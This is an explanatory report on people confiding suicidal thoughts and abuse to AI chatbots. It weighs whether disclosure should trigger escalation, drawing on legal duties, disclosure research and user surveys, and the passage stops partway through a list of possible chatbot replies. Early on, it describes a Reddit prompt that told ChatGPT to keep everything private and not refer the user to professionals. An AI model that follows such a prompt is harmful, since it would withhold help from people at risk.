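# Telling machines about suicide and abuse, and the duty to escalate

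## What question does confiding in a machine raise?

People tell AI chatbots about thoughts of suicide and about abuse, and some of them tell no one else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, told OpenAI's ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide in early February 2025 in Ithaca, New York, where she was living with her parents. Months later the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, as Rhitu Chatterjee reported in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

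Rottenberg had set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt from Reddit. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine*, the prompt told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to mental health professionals. But when she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing, it praised her for sharing them and listed six steps, including professional help, a safety plan and the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. It is unclear whether she contacted the line.

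Should a *disclosure* lead to *escalation*? Therapists, crisis lines and courts faced this question long before chatbots. Disclosure here means telling someone, or something, about one's own suicidal thoughts, abuse or other sensitive facts. Escalation is any step that brings another human into the matter, from a staff reviewer to the police. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT.

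Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to anyone else. Without it, she told NPR, more of the distress would have reached the friend, the therapist or the family, and Sophie might be alive. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who hid her own suicidal thoughts when she was 25, thinks it is unfair to blame the chatbot for this. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), she points out that people confided suicidal thoughts to diaries and unsent letters long before AI, and argues that confiding in a chatbot that gives no harmful advice or encouragement is better than being entirely alone with them. A reader who had lost a husband to suicide replied that being able to say "suicidal" to ChatGPT, without anyone calling the police, had been integral to surviving.

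Reiley thinks the chatbot replaced confiding in a person, while Freedenthal thinks it replaced silence. Nobody can settle that in one woman's case, but studies of many people might, at least roughly.

### Thoughts, plans, intent and attempts

The word "suicidal" covers states that differ greatly in danger. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines *suicidal ideation* in its *Definitions* as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, which the US veterans' health service developed with the CDC, separates ideation with intent from ideation without it. Intent requires evidence that the person wishes to die, means to bring about their death and understands the probable consequences, so someone who has intrusive thoughts of suicide but no wish to die has ideation without intent. Preparatory acts are steps towards an attempt that have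 not yet created any potential for harm. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act that could cause injury, done with any intent to die, whether or not injury follows.

A plan is harder to pin down than any of these. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers asked 263 people who had thought about suicide, but had no history of acting on it, whether they had ever made a plan. Two thirds said no. When the researchers asked those who said no about particular steps, 47 of the 161 who answered had already taken some preparatory action. A single yes-or-no question about a plan will therefore miss some people who have begun to prepare, whether a person or a machine asks it.

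The CDC's *Self-Directed Violence Surveillance* warns that a person's own view of their intent can change within a few hours, so an answer given at midnight may no longer hold by morning. It also rejects the word "suicidality" because the term combines thoughts and behaviour, which differ in how often they occur, what follows from them and what helps.

Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. The US government's mental health agency, SAMHSA (2026), estimates from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. About one adult attempted suicide for every six who had serious thoughts of it. The proportion was higher among adolescents aged 12 to 17, at more than one in four, with 2.6 million reporting serious thoughts and 738,000 an attempt. These figures are self-reported,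 so they miss anyone who hid their thoughts or attempts from the survey. Over a lifetime, somewhat under a third of people who ever think about suicide attempt it.

Death by suicide is far rarer still. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had voiced suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. In the studies that followed groups over time, for nine years on average, 0.3% of people with suicidal thoughts outside psychiatric care died by suicide, as did 3.9% of those in psychiatric samples. These are rough averages because the studies varied widely. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans, the link with later suicide was considerably stronger than for suicidal thoughts in general, which is one reason to distinguish plans from thoughts.

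In the same pooled data, about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when someone earlier recorded whether they had. Expressing such thoughts also does not reliably identify the people in most danger. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal ideation in 76.4% of emergency presentations to a general psychiatric service, but ideation was only very weakly associated with suicide. Any response to disclosure will therefore mostly reach people who were not going to die by suicide, and it will miss many of those who do.

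### What can follow a disclosure

The possible responses form a ladder, ordered here by how much control the person who disclosed gives up.

| Response | What happens | Who else learns of it | Does the person agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive talk | The conversation goes on | No one | Nothing to agree to |
| Referral | The person gets a helpline number or other resource and decides whether to use it | No one, unless the person makes contact | Yes, by making contact |
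| Warm handoff | A human helper joins while the conversation is still open | The helper | Yes, at the time |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Someone the person named earlier gets a message | The contact, and any staff who review the case | Yes, in advance |
| Alert to a parent | A minor's parent gets a message | The parent, and any staff who review the case | Not necessarily |
| Involuntary intervention | Police or medical responders go to the person | The responders, and often family or neighbours | No |

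Rottenberg received supportive talk and a referral. Holly Wilcox, who runs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and suggested that one might at some point join the chat. If the user agreed, that would be a warm handoff. OpenAI took a different approach in May 2026 with Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets users name a person beforehand. If a small staff team sees a serious safety concern, that person gets a short message with the general reason and no transcript. The staff review itself counts as escalation, even if no message goes out.

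The ladder ranks responses by how much control the person loses, which can differ from how much harm they suffer. For a teenager whose father beats him, an alert to a parent may be more dangerous than a visit from the police.

### The duties that people already have

Therapists' duty to protect people endangered by their patients grew out of one killing. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman, according to the complaint her parents later brought. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. They held Poddar briefly, found him rational and let him go, and no one warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her that October. In the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the majority held that a therapist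 who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger must give it. They added that the bungled attempt to confine Poddar might have deterred him from seeking more therapy. The court reheard the case and replaced that decision with *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), which set out a broader *duty to protect*. When a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, whether by a warning, a call to the police or some other step. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," Justice Tobriner wrote for the majority. The parties settled out of court, but other states relied on the decision to expand legal duties under their own laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*.

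This duty would not have covered Rottenberg even if Harry had been human. Therapists have other professional obligations to a suicidal patient, but the Tarasoff duty concerns violence to somebody else. It also depends on what the California Supreme Court called a special relationship, which a therapist has with a patient. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so the court found they had no duty to warn her. It is unclear whether a company has such a relationship with a user who asks its software to play a therapist.

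Legislatures, rather than judges, created *mandatory reporting*. Their laws require certain people, typically teachers, doctors and social workers, to report abuse to the authorities even if they only suspect it. Every US state has such a law for children, and many have one for vulnerable adults. A teacher who suspects abuse must report it and has little room to consider whether the report will help the child, whereas a therapist under the duty to protect may choose among several reasonable steps.

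A chatbot's users may bring it any of these matters, and the moral claims differ. With suicide, the person who tells is also the person in danger, and an adult has a strong claim to decide who knows, though the claim weakens if the intent may pass within hours. A child who tells of abuse is a victim, often of an adult who controls the home, and few people would leave the decision wholly to the child. An adult whose partner is violent is also a victim, but may know better than any outsider what would happen if the police came. When someone threatens another person, the speaker is the source of the danger and the person most at risk is not in the conversation. A rule that suits threats may be a bad rule for suicide, and it would be a mistake to extend the Tarasoff duty to the other cases just because it is the one that courts have worked out.

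### The argument to test

Most of the dispute about chatbots and escalation turns on an argument with three steps, each of which evidence could support or undermine:

1. People disclose more to machines than they do to other people.
2. Acting on a disclosure helps the person who made it.
3. The prospect of action makes people disclose less. This loss is *deterrence*.

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people feel they are a burden to one another, while a chatbot is free, is always available and does not judge. That is a plausible reason for people to tell a machine more, but it does not measure whether they do. It is also unclear whether action helps. The VA/DoD's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (2024), a guideline for clinicians who treat American veterans and service members, rates the evidence as insufficient to recommend for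 or against crisis lines. Freedenthal predicts that far fewer suicidal people will confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other humans.

Judges have already debated this question. Justice Clark, dissenting in 1976, wrote that a duty to warn would deter potentially violent people from seeking treatment, keep those who did seek it from speaking freely, and destroy the trust that treatment depends on. He was certain that violence would increase overall. The majority called the damage to patients uncertain and conjectural, and thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Much of their disagreement was about how many patients would stop confiding and how much good the warnings would do.

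A little algebra shows how the quantities fit together. Let *v* be the average good that comes of telling the machine, compared with whatever the person would otherwise have done. Let *b* be the average extra good that escalation adds, and *d* the share of people who stop telling because they expect it. Without escalation, each person who would have told gains *v*. With it, only a share 1 − *d* still tell, and each of those gains *v* + *b*. Escalation does more good overall when

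(1 − *d*)(*v* + *b*) > *v*, which is the same as *b* > *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prospect of escalation stops a fifth of people from confiding. To make up for that loss, escalation has to add only a quarter as much good, for each person who still confides, as confiding does without it. If half stop confiding, it has to add as much good as confiding does, and if four fifths stop, four times as much.

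Whether people tell machines more than they tell each other matters because it affects *v*, the value of the conversations that escalation deters. If people tell a chatbot only what they would have told a friend anyway, *v* is close to zero, and deterring them does almost no harm because they will tell the friend instead. If Freedenthal is right and the alternative is silence, *v* may be large. If Reiley is right and the chatbot drew her daughter away from people who could have helped, *v* is negative, and losing some of these conversations would be a gain. So neither the share of users whom escalation silences nor a finding that it helps those it reaches is enough by itself to settle whether a chatbot should escalate.

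The averages leave out two complications. Most people with ideation never attempt suicide, so *b* has to include every police visit to someone who was in no danger, and any fright or distrust it caused. The people who fall silent may also differ from those who keep talking. Freedenthal observes that some people hide their intentions because they do not want anyone to stop them. If they are the first to go quiet, *d* understates the loss.

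Each rung of the ladder also has its own *b* and *d*. A warm handoff that the user can decline may frighten off very few people, while an unannounced police visit may frighten off many, so the argument could succeed against involuntary intervention but fail against a handoff.

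## Do people reveal more to a computer than to a person?

Since the late 1960s, survey researchers have been testing whether people tell machines more than they tell each other. Most wanted to measure drug use and crime rather than suicide, and they suspected that people would not admit to taking drugs or breaking the law if an interviewer asked.

Researchers study this question with *mode-effect* experiments, which randomly assign people to answer the same questions aloud to an interviewer, on paper, or alone at a computer. Random assignment means that each group should contain about the same share of people who have, for example, attempted suicide. If 6% of the interviewed group and 9% of the computer group report an attempt, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, then the way of asking caused the gap. Some researchers instead ask the same people twice, using a different method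 each time, but then the first answer can influence the second.

The experiment shows that answers differ, but not which answers are true. Researchers usually take the higher rate as the more honest one, because people have many reasons to hide an arrest or a beating and few to invent one. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, call this "more is better" assumption mostly untested, though the few checks they list support it. When researchers compared students' answers with university records, students who answered on the web under-reported their bad grades less than those who answered by telephone. In another check, answers given on a computer matched drug tests better than answers given on paper.

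People do not always reveal more to a computer. The Guttmacher Institute summarised a randomised study of unmarried young women in rural Malawi, in which 48% of those who spoke to an interviewer said they had had sex, compared with 35% of those who used a computer. The computer group reported more partners but also contradicted themselves more often, and the interview answers matched the results of infection tests more closely.

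### From a 1973 program to 460 comparisons

In 1973 John Greist, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues used an early computer interview to question 22 suicidal patients. The program summarised each patient's condition and predicted whether they would attempt suicide. The patients preferred it to talking to a physician. According to Time's *A computer may know*, the team also compared the program's predictions with therapists' in 72 cases. The program was better than experienced clinicians at identifying people who attempted suicide and slightly worse at identifying those who did not.

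That was a promising start, but it is weak evidence that patients disclose more to a computer. A program may predict better because it weighs the answers more consistently, even if patients tell it nothing new. More direct evidence came in 1989, when data from Levine and colleagues suggested that patients would confide things to a computer that they might not tell the clinician, according to the review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*.

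Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994, with 100 measures in all. One experiment might count crimes and another score a psychiatric test, so they converted every result to a common unit, *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individuals' scores spread). People disclosed more on computers, with an overall *d* of 0.33, or 0.21 after they removed six outlying studies. The difference was 0.62 when computers were compared with interviews, but only 0.20 when they were compared with paper.

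If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 would mean that the typical computer user disclosed more than about 73 of every 100 people who spoke to an interviewer. A *d* of 0.20 would mean that the same person disclosed more than about 58 of every 100 people who filled in paper forms.

Computers increased disclosure more for sensitive questions (an effect of 0.35) than for others (0.16), and more among medical and psychiatric patients. The average effect was 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and significantly smaller, though still present, in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler wondered whether people had grown used to computers, or whether forms on a screen had come to look more like forms on paper. Their data gave little support to the first explanation, since the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults.

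Richman and colleagues (1999) pooled 61 studies and 673 effect sizes to compare how much people distort their answers to present themselves as better than they are. They found almost no difference between computer and paper questionnaires, but less distortion in computerised interviews than in face-to-face ones. On most measures, computer users distorted little when they were alone, anonymous and able to go back and change an answer. Most of the measures were scales of personality or social desirability, so the results bear only indirectly on whether someone will admit to a suicide attempt.

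Gnambs and Kaspar's meta-analysis, which is closer to the subject, combined 460 effect sizes from 48 samples, a total of 125,672 people surveyed between 1991 and 2010. Every experiment compared an anonymous paper form with an anonymous computer form. Overall, the percentage of people who said yes was 1.19 times as high on the computer as on paper. So if 100 people in a thousand admit something on paper, about 119 would admit it on a computer.

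The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. For the questions that matter most here, about physical abuse, sexual abuse, and suicide plans or attempts, it was 1.07. At that ratio, 107 people in a thousand would say yes instead of 100, but the data are compatible with anything from about 96 to 120, which is too uncertain to show an effect.

Gnambs and Kaspar found that the computer's advantage over paper in getting people to disclose generally grew as questions became more sensitive. They judged sensitivity by how many American teenagers skipped a question in a national school survey, relative to how many answered yes. By that measure, the question about suicide plans or attempts was less sensitive than the one about alcohol. Sexual abuse ranked near the top, yet the computer's advantage there was much smaller than its rank predicted. People are readier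 to admit cocaine use on a screen than on paper, but the screen seems to make less difference for abuse.

Being alone made a large difference. In the American samples, the predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered by themselves and 1.18 when others were answering nearby. The pooled surveys all date from 2010 or earlier, so they show how people treated desktop computers and early web forms, which may differ from how they treat a phone they carry everywhere.

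### Telling about violence

Doctors and nurses who screen for partner violence ask every woman they see the same few questions. If people reveal more to a computer than to a person, clinics should find more cases when women answer those questions on a computer.

*Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2006) reports a trial in emergency departments, family practices and women's health clinics in Ontario. Researchers assigned women by clinic day or shift to answer questions from a nurse or doctor, on a paper form or on a computer, and about 2,460 took part. The women liked the face-to-face questions least, but using a computer did not raise the number who reported violence.

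Hussain, Sprague and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparison of the Types of Screening Tool Administration Methods*, pooled six randomised trials and concluded that computers lead to higher disclosure. Their figures support this only weakly. The odds of disclosing were 0.63 times as high face to face as on a computer (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.30), and 1.23 times as high on a computer as on paper (0.92 to 1.64). Both intervals include 1, the value that represents no difference. Disclosure was about the same on paper as in an interview.

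Computer screening can also miss people who would tell a clinician. The review *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions* describes a study of 250 women who were screened by both a computer and a clinician. Of these, 85 reported violence to the computer and 67 to the clinician, including 60 who told both. So 25 women told only the computer, and seven told only the clinician. In one American study, low-income African American women disclosed less by computer than in person. Fincher (2013), in *Effect of face-to-face interview versus computer-assisted self-interview on disclosure*, names poverty, low social support and past discrimination as reasons such women may be especially unlikely to report violence at all. Another review, *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery*, found a similar preference for face-to-face conversation in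 a Portuguese study, though most of the studies it covered favoured remote or computer screening.

The large gaps come from household and school surveys in poorer countries, where people often cannot read a form. Researchers there use audio self-interviews, in which the person hears recorded questions through headphones and taps an answer on a tablet, so nobody nearby knows the question. In *Advancing the Measurement of Violence in and Around Schools*, Smarrelli, Kadzamira and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some 6,000 Malawian children aged 8 to 12 to a tablet or an interviewer, at home or at school. Among children surveyed at home, 14% of those with an interviewer reported some form of sexual violence, ranging from sexual comments to forced sex, compared with nearly 31% of those with a tablet. Reports of emotional violence by school staff were 88% higher with the tablet, and reports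 of physical bullying were 20% higher.

Adults showed smaller gains in Senegal. *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal* (Peterman, Dione and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 3,400 women and girls. Reports of violence were higher among those who used the tablet, by 4 to 7 percentage points for violence by partners and 6 to 12 points for violence by others. Six of the eight earlier experiments reviewed in the paper also found significant differences in the expected direction. In Kenya, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Are People or Computers Better at Asking Difficult Questions* reports a gap of nearly 30 points in reported physical violence.

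Some of the extra disclosure to computers may be error. Park, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Private but Misunderstood?*, asked women in rural Liberia and Malawi about partner violence and added harmless placebo questions that nobody has a reason to lie about. Using a tablet changed the answers to those too. About a third of the women answered basic screening questions wrongly on the tablet, and the placebo answers changed even among women who passed the screening.

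Mistakes of this kind raise the reported rate when the true rate is low, even if nobody has become more candid. Suppose that 10% of women have experienced some kind of violence and that a fifth of all the women misunderstand the device and tap yes or no at random. The reported rate on one question is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. Surveys often count anyone who says yes to at least one of several questions. With three questions, seven in eight of the random tappers will say yes at least once, and the reported rate rises to 25.5%.

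The same kind of error could have inflated the Malawian result. If a fifth of the children had tapped at random through a long enough list of questions, a rate of 14% would have become about 31%. Smarrelli and colleagues found that children using the tablet failed attention checks more often and misunderstood some questions about sexual violence. The result held after they corrected those answers and then dropped the children who had failed the checks. This is only partly reassuring, because women who passed the checks in Park and colleagues' experiment still made errors. Better evidence that error was not the only cause is that children also reported more sexual violence when surveyed at school than when surveyed at home, since a change of location should not make them press the wrong button. Smarrelli and colleagues think the spaces they used at school made it clearer to children that nobody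 could overhear.

### Who people think is listening

Because a form on a screen has no face and can't reply, researchers have also tried virtual interviewers, which are animated characters or voices that ask questions aloud. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues used one to separate the effect of believing that a human is observing from the effect of a human actually observing. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's summary, only the belief affected people's answers.

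*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a paper about conversational software, cites a 2016 experiment in which Matthew Pickard and colleagues compared human and animated interviewers as evidence that people may feel less judged by a machine. In 2020, Pickard and Catherine Roster asked whether seeing a face holds people back, and found that people were more willing to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment that points somewhat the other way, in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people as the interviewer's presence did. Perhaps a face has to move and react to remind people strongly enough of a person.

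If people confide more in a computer because they believe nobody is watching, a company can make them less candid by announcing that staff review conversations, even if no one ever reads theirs. Keeping the review secret would preserve their candour only by misleading them. Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that a false sense of privacy at the keyboard would make it easy to extract sensitive information from people.

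*Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of self-disclosure in face-to-face and computer-mediated communication, found that people disclosed more face to face. This is compatible with the mode-effect experiments, though it seems to contradict them. The studies it pooled compared typing or a video call with sitting in the same room, and the listener was human in each case. A friend who reads a typed confession can still pity the writer, gossip or phone the writer's parents. Mode-effect experiments remove the listener, or at least the sense of one. People may therefore say less to each other through a computer than in person, and still say more to a computer when nobody is on the other end.

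A chatbot falls somewhere between these experiments, since it converses like a person but nobody need be there. Unlike people filling in a survey form, its users often bring up the painful subject unasked. Almost every experiment here measured answers to direct questions, and answering yes is easier than finding the words. The human in the comparison was usually a stranger, such as a fieldworker or a nurse. These designs therefore cannot show whether Sophie Rottenberg would have told a best friend less than a machine, for reasons that other people share. They can establish only part of *v*, the value of telling the machine compared with whatever the person would otherwise have done.

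### The sealed envelope

Three things usually change together when a computer replaces an interviewer. People answer a machine instead of a person, nobody in the room can see or hear their answers, and those answers are less likely to have consequences. Which of these changes leads people to reveal more matters a great deal for escalation, because escalation restores the consequences while people are still talking to a machine.

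Deming, Harris and colleagues studied disclosure without a computer in *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods*. They asked the same people about suicidal thoughts in a telephone interview, then face to face in a laboratory, and finally on a survey that participants sealed in an envelope. The telephone interviewers first took each person's name, address and phone number and explained the limits of confidentiality. For the sealed survey, the researchers promised that they would never link the answers to a name and would not look at them until they had collected all the data. They also kept the answers separate from the risk assessment that could lead to unwanted help.

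Among people in a Boston community sample who had denied on the telephone that they had ever thought of killing themselves, 5.4% reported such thoughts in the face-to-face interview and 16.7% in the envelope. Among depressed veterans who had also denied such thoughts on the telephone, the figures were 11.7% and 23.7%. The groups were small, and in the community sample the rise was from two people to six. The veterans also reported more suicide attempts in the envelope. Of the 123 who told the interviewer that they had never attempted suicide, 11 wrote in the envelope that they had, while only one of the 37 who told the interviewer about an attempt wrote that they had never made one.

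So paper alone brought out suicidal thoughts that an interviewer had missed. The promise may not be the reason, because the envelope always came last. By then people had answered similar questions several times, which may have jogged their memory, and the wording varied a little. In the community sample, eight of the people with suicidal thoughts reported an attempt on the telephone and 14 reported one in the laboratory, and those 14 told the face-to-face interviewer exactly what they wrote in the envelope. Nobody whose answers about suicidal thoughts changed admitted to having answered inaccurately on purpose. On the same sealed survey, only 6.6% of the veterans who had denied suicidal thoughts ticked either of two specific ones, such as "I should kill myself", while 23.7% said yes to the general question. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from uncertainty about what counts as a suicidal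 thought.

A Japanese trial in prenatal care avoids the problem of order because it randomly assigned each woman to one method. *Self-administered questionnaire versus interview as a screening method for intimate partner violence* reports that 32 of 165 women disclosed violence to an interviewer and 48 of 163 did so on a paper questionnaire. Comparing such designs shows which of the three causes each one varied.

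| Comparison | Did a machine replace a person or paper? | Did privacy change? | Did the consequences change? | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnambs and Kaspar: paper form, then computer form | Yes | Slightly | No, all anonymous | 7% more yes answers on abuse and suicide attempts, possibly chance |
| *Self-administered questionnaire versus interview as a screening method for intimate partner violence*: interview, then paper | No | Yes | Not by design | 19.4%, then 29.4% |
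| Smarrelli and colleagues: interview at home, then tablet | Yes | Yes | Not by design | 14%, then nearly 31% |
| Deming and colleagues: interview, then sealed envelope | No | Yes | Yes | 5.4%, then 16.7%; veterans 11.7%, then 23.7% |

Using a computer seems to increase disclosure only a little by itself, at least for abuse and suicide attempts. Privacy increases it a good deal, and paper forms can be private too. Gnambs and Kaspar describe an experiment in which people considered a computer no more anonymous than a paper form but trusted it more to keep their answers from others around them, so even the computer's small effect may be partly due to privacy.

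The effect of having no consequences is harder to isolate, because no row of the table varies consequences alone. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded every survey that could identify its respondents, since earlier research had suggested that people reveal more to computers only when they are anonymous. If so, the computer's advantage might shrink or vanish for someone logged in under their own name.

An experiment in Nigeria and Rwanda came closest to removing all consequences of disclosure while keeping a human interviewer. *Method Matters*, by Claire Cullen, compared face-to-face interviews and tablets with a "list experiment", in which the interviewer reads out several statements and the woman says only how many are true of her. Other women, chosen at random, hear the same list plus a statement about violence. If the average is 2.0 without that statement and 2.3 with it, about 30% of women have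 experienced the violence, but nobody can tell which statements any one woman counted. Reports of partner violence rose with the list. The tablet made no difference in Nigeria, or to reports of physical partner violence in Rwanda. This suggests that some women feared being identified and that the tablet did not reassure them. But other researchers who used lists to ask about partner violence found no increase in reports, and the method confuses many people.

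Some people, however, disclose abuse even when doing so has consequences. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) describes a private questionnaire for women on examination-room computers in South Carolina. Staff sent relatives out first, and a yes to violence alerted the clinician. The questionnaire identified 130 of 8,895 women, or 1.5%, while an older checklist identified 9 of 17,433. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because the nurses who filled in the checklist used their own judgement instead of asking patients set questions. Even 1.5% is well below the 5.9% of American women who report partner violence in a year. Many of the women never completed the questionnaire, and some who did may have held back because they guessed who would see their answers. A later section covers experiments that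 vary only the promise of confidentiality, which can better separate these explanations.

*Computer-assisted screening for intimate partner violence and control* (2009) reports a trial at a Toronto family practice. Before seeing the doctor, 144 women filled in a computer questionnaire and the results went into their charts, while 149 others had an ordinary appointment. Recordings of the visits showed that doctors and patients were 1.4 times as likely to have an opportunity to discuss violence or control after the computer screening. Doctors also detected about twice as many women at risk, though the confidence interval, from 0.9 to 4.1 times, includes the possibility of no effect. The women saw benefits in the computer screening, but some worried about their privacy. The trial did not measure whether women were safer after their doctors found out.

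## What do people tell chatbots about suicide and abuse, and why?

Many people who think about suicide or suffer abuse have at some point hidden it from a doctor or nurse. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed two groups of American adults online in 2015, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. The survey asked whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of those who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% of the younger group and 40.0% of the older group had withheld at least one. The share was 42% in both groups for abuse, and 38% in the younger group and 37% in the older for suicidal thoughts.

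The question was whether people had *ever* held back, so these shares include anyone who kept quiet at one appointment and spoke up at the next. The respondents also came from online panels that do not represent the whole country, though the two groups gave similar answers despite a 25-year gap in average age.

Embarrassment was the most common reason for not telling, given in just over 70% of cases in each group. In more than half of cases, people did not want to be judged or lectured, to have the information in their medical record, or to have to do something difficult afterwards, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist. So people worried about the consequences of telling as well as how it would feel. A chatbot spares them both worries if nothing they type goes any further, but once a company starts alerting other people, they have reason to worry again, at least about the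 consequences.

### How many people tell a chatbot

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

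NPR based its estimate of 1.35 million people a week on 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that the number had grown to 1.2 billion by early November 2026, citing Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI. If the share has not changed since October 2025, that would mean about 1.8 million people a week.

The share may well have changed, and it was uncertain to begin with. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful number of real cases. As an illustration, if the 0.15% were simply the share of users the system flagged, and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand people who were in no danger, two thirds of the 1.8 million would be false alarms. The system must also miss some people,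 which lowers the estimate. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

The estimate leaves out people who have suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent, and everyone who uses another company's chatbot. It also cannot show how many of these people had already told a friend or a doctor.

### Why a chatbot and not a person

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They based their survey questions on themes that recurred in 230 Reddit posts by people who described both mental distress and using AI. Everyone surveyed had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recently experienced mental health problems, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or emergency psychiatric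 care.

In the past year, 51.5% of this group had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves, and 37.1% had thought specifically of killing themselves. But 71.3% were seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without any such care. Sophie Rottenberg also had a therapist and a close friend, and her parents had found doctors for her.

Participants could tick as many reasons for turning to AI as they liked.

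| Reason for turning to AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
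| Were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The fear in the last row was sometimes practical. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, wrote that nobody would be there to watch him if the participant were hospitalized.

When participants named their single most important reason, 49.0% chose one about other people, 18.8% chose cost or delay, and 5.9% chose distrust or fear of the health system. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may fill a gap in disclosure as well as in access to care. The data support this, but less strongly than the totals suggest, because the survey offered four reasons about other people and only two about cost and delay. That averages about 12% for each reason about other people and 9% for each reason about access. Cost would probably have mattered more in a survey of people who have no therapist and cannot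 get one.

Not wanting to be a burden is a worrying reason to confide in a chatbot rather than a person. The interpersonal theory of suicide holds that people come to want to die partly because they believe others would be better off without them. Someone who keeps quiet to spare a friend may be acting on that belief. The survey question did not measure it, though, and plenty of people who are in no danger also dislike worrying their friends. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley, who found that people underestimate how willing others are to help and overestimate how inconvenient they find it. Someone who always takes their distress to a chatbot may never find this out.

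*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found the same reasons in written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. A third said they feared that people would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend to turn to at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Not wanting to burden anyone came up less often than in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, perhaps because people wrote these answers in their own words instead of ticking items on a list.

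Some people's distress involved those they would normally confide in. One person had nobody to turn to but a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to family or friends, who lived in what this person called a homophobic area. A chatbot is useful in such cases because it offers a listener outside the person's close relationships.

These reasons suggest that even an alert to a trusted friend could scare people off. It involves neither the police nor a psychiatric ward, but it does what 62.4% of the participants were trying to avoid.

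### What people want a chatbot to do next

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking of killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants then ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate:

- show standard crisis resources at once, before going on with the conversation
- acknowledge what the person said, then show standard crisis resources
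- ask a few questions about safety and context, then offer resources or next steps that fit the answers
- ask what kind of help the person wants, and keep talking while offering options
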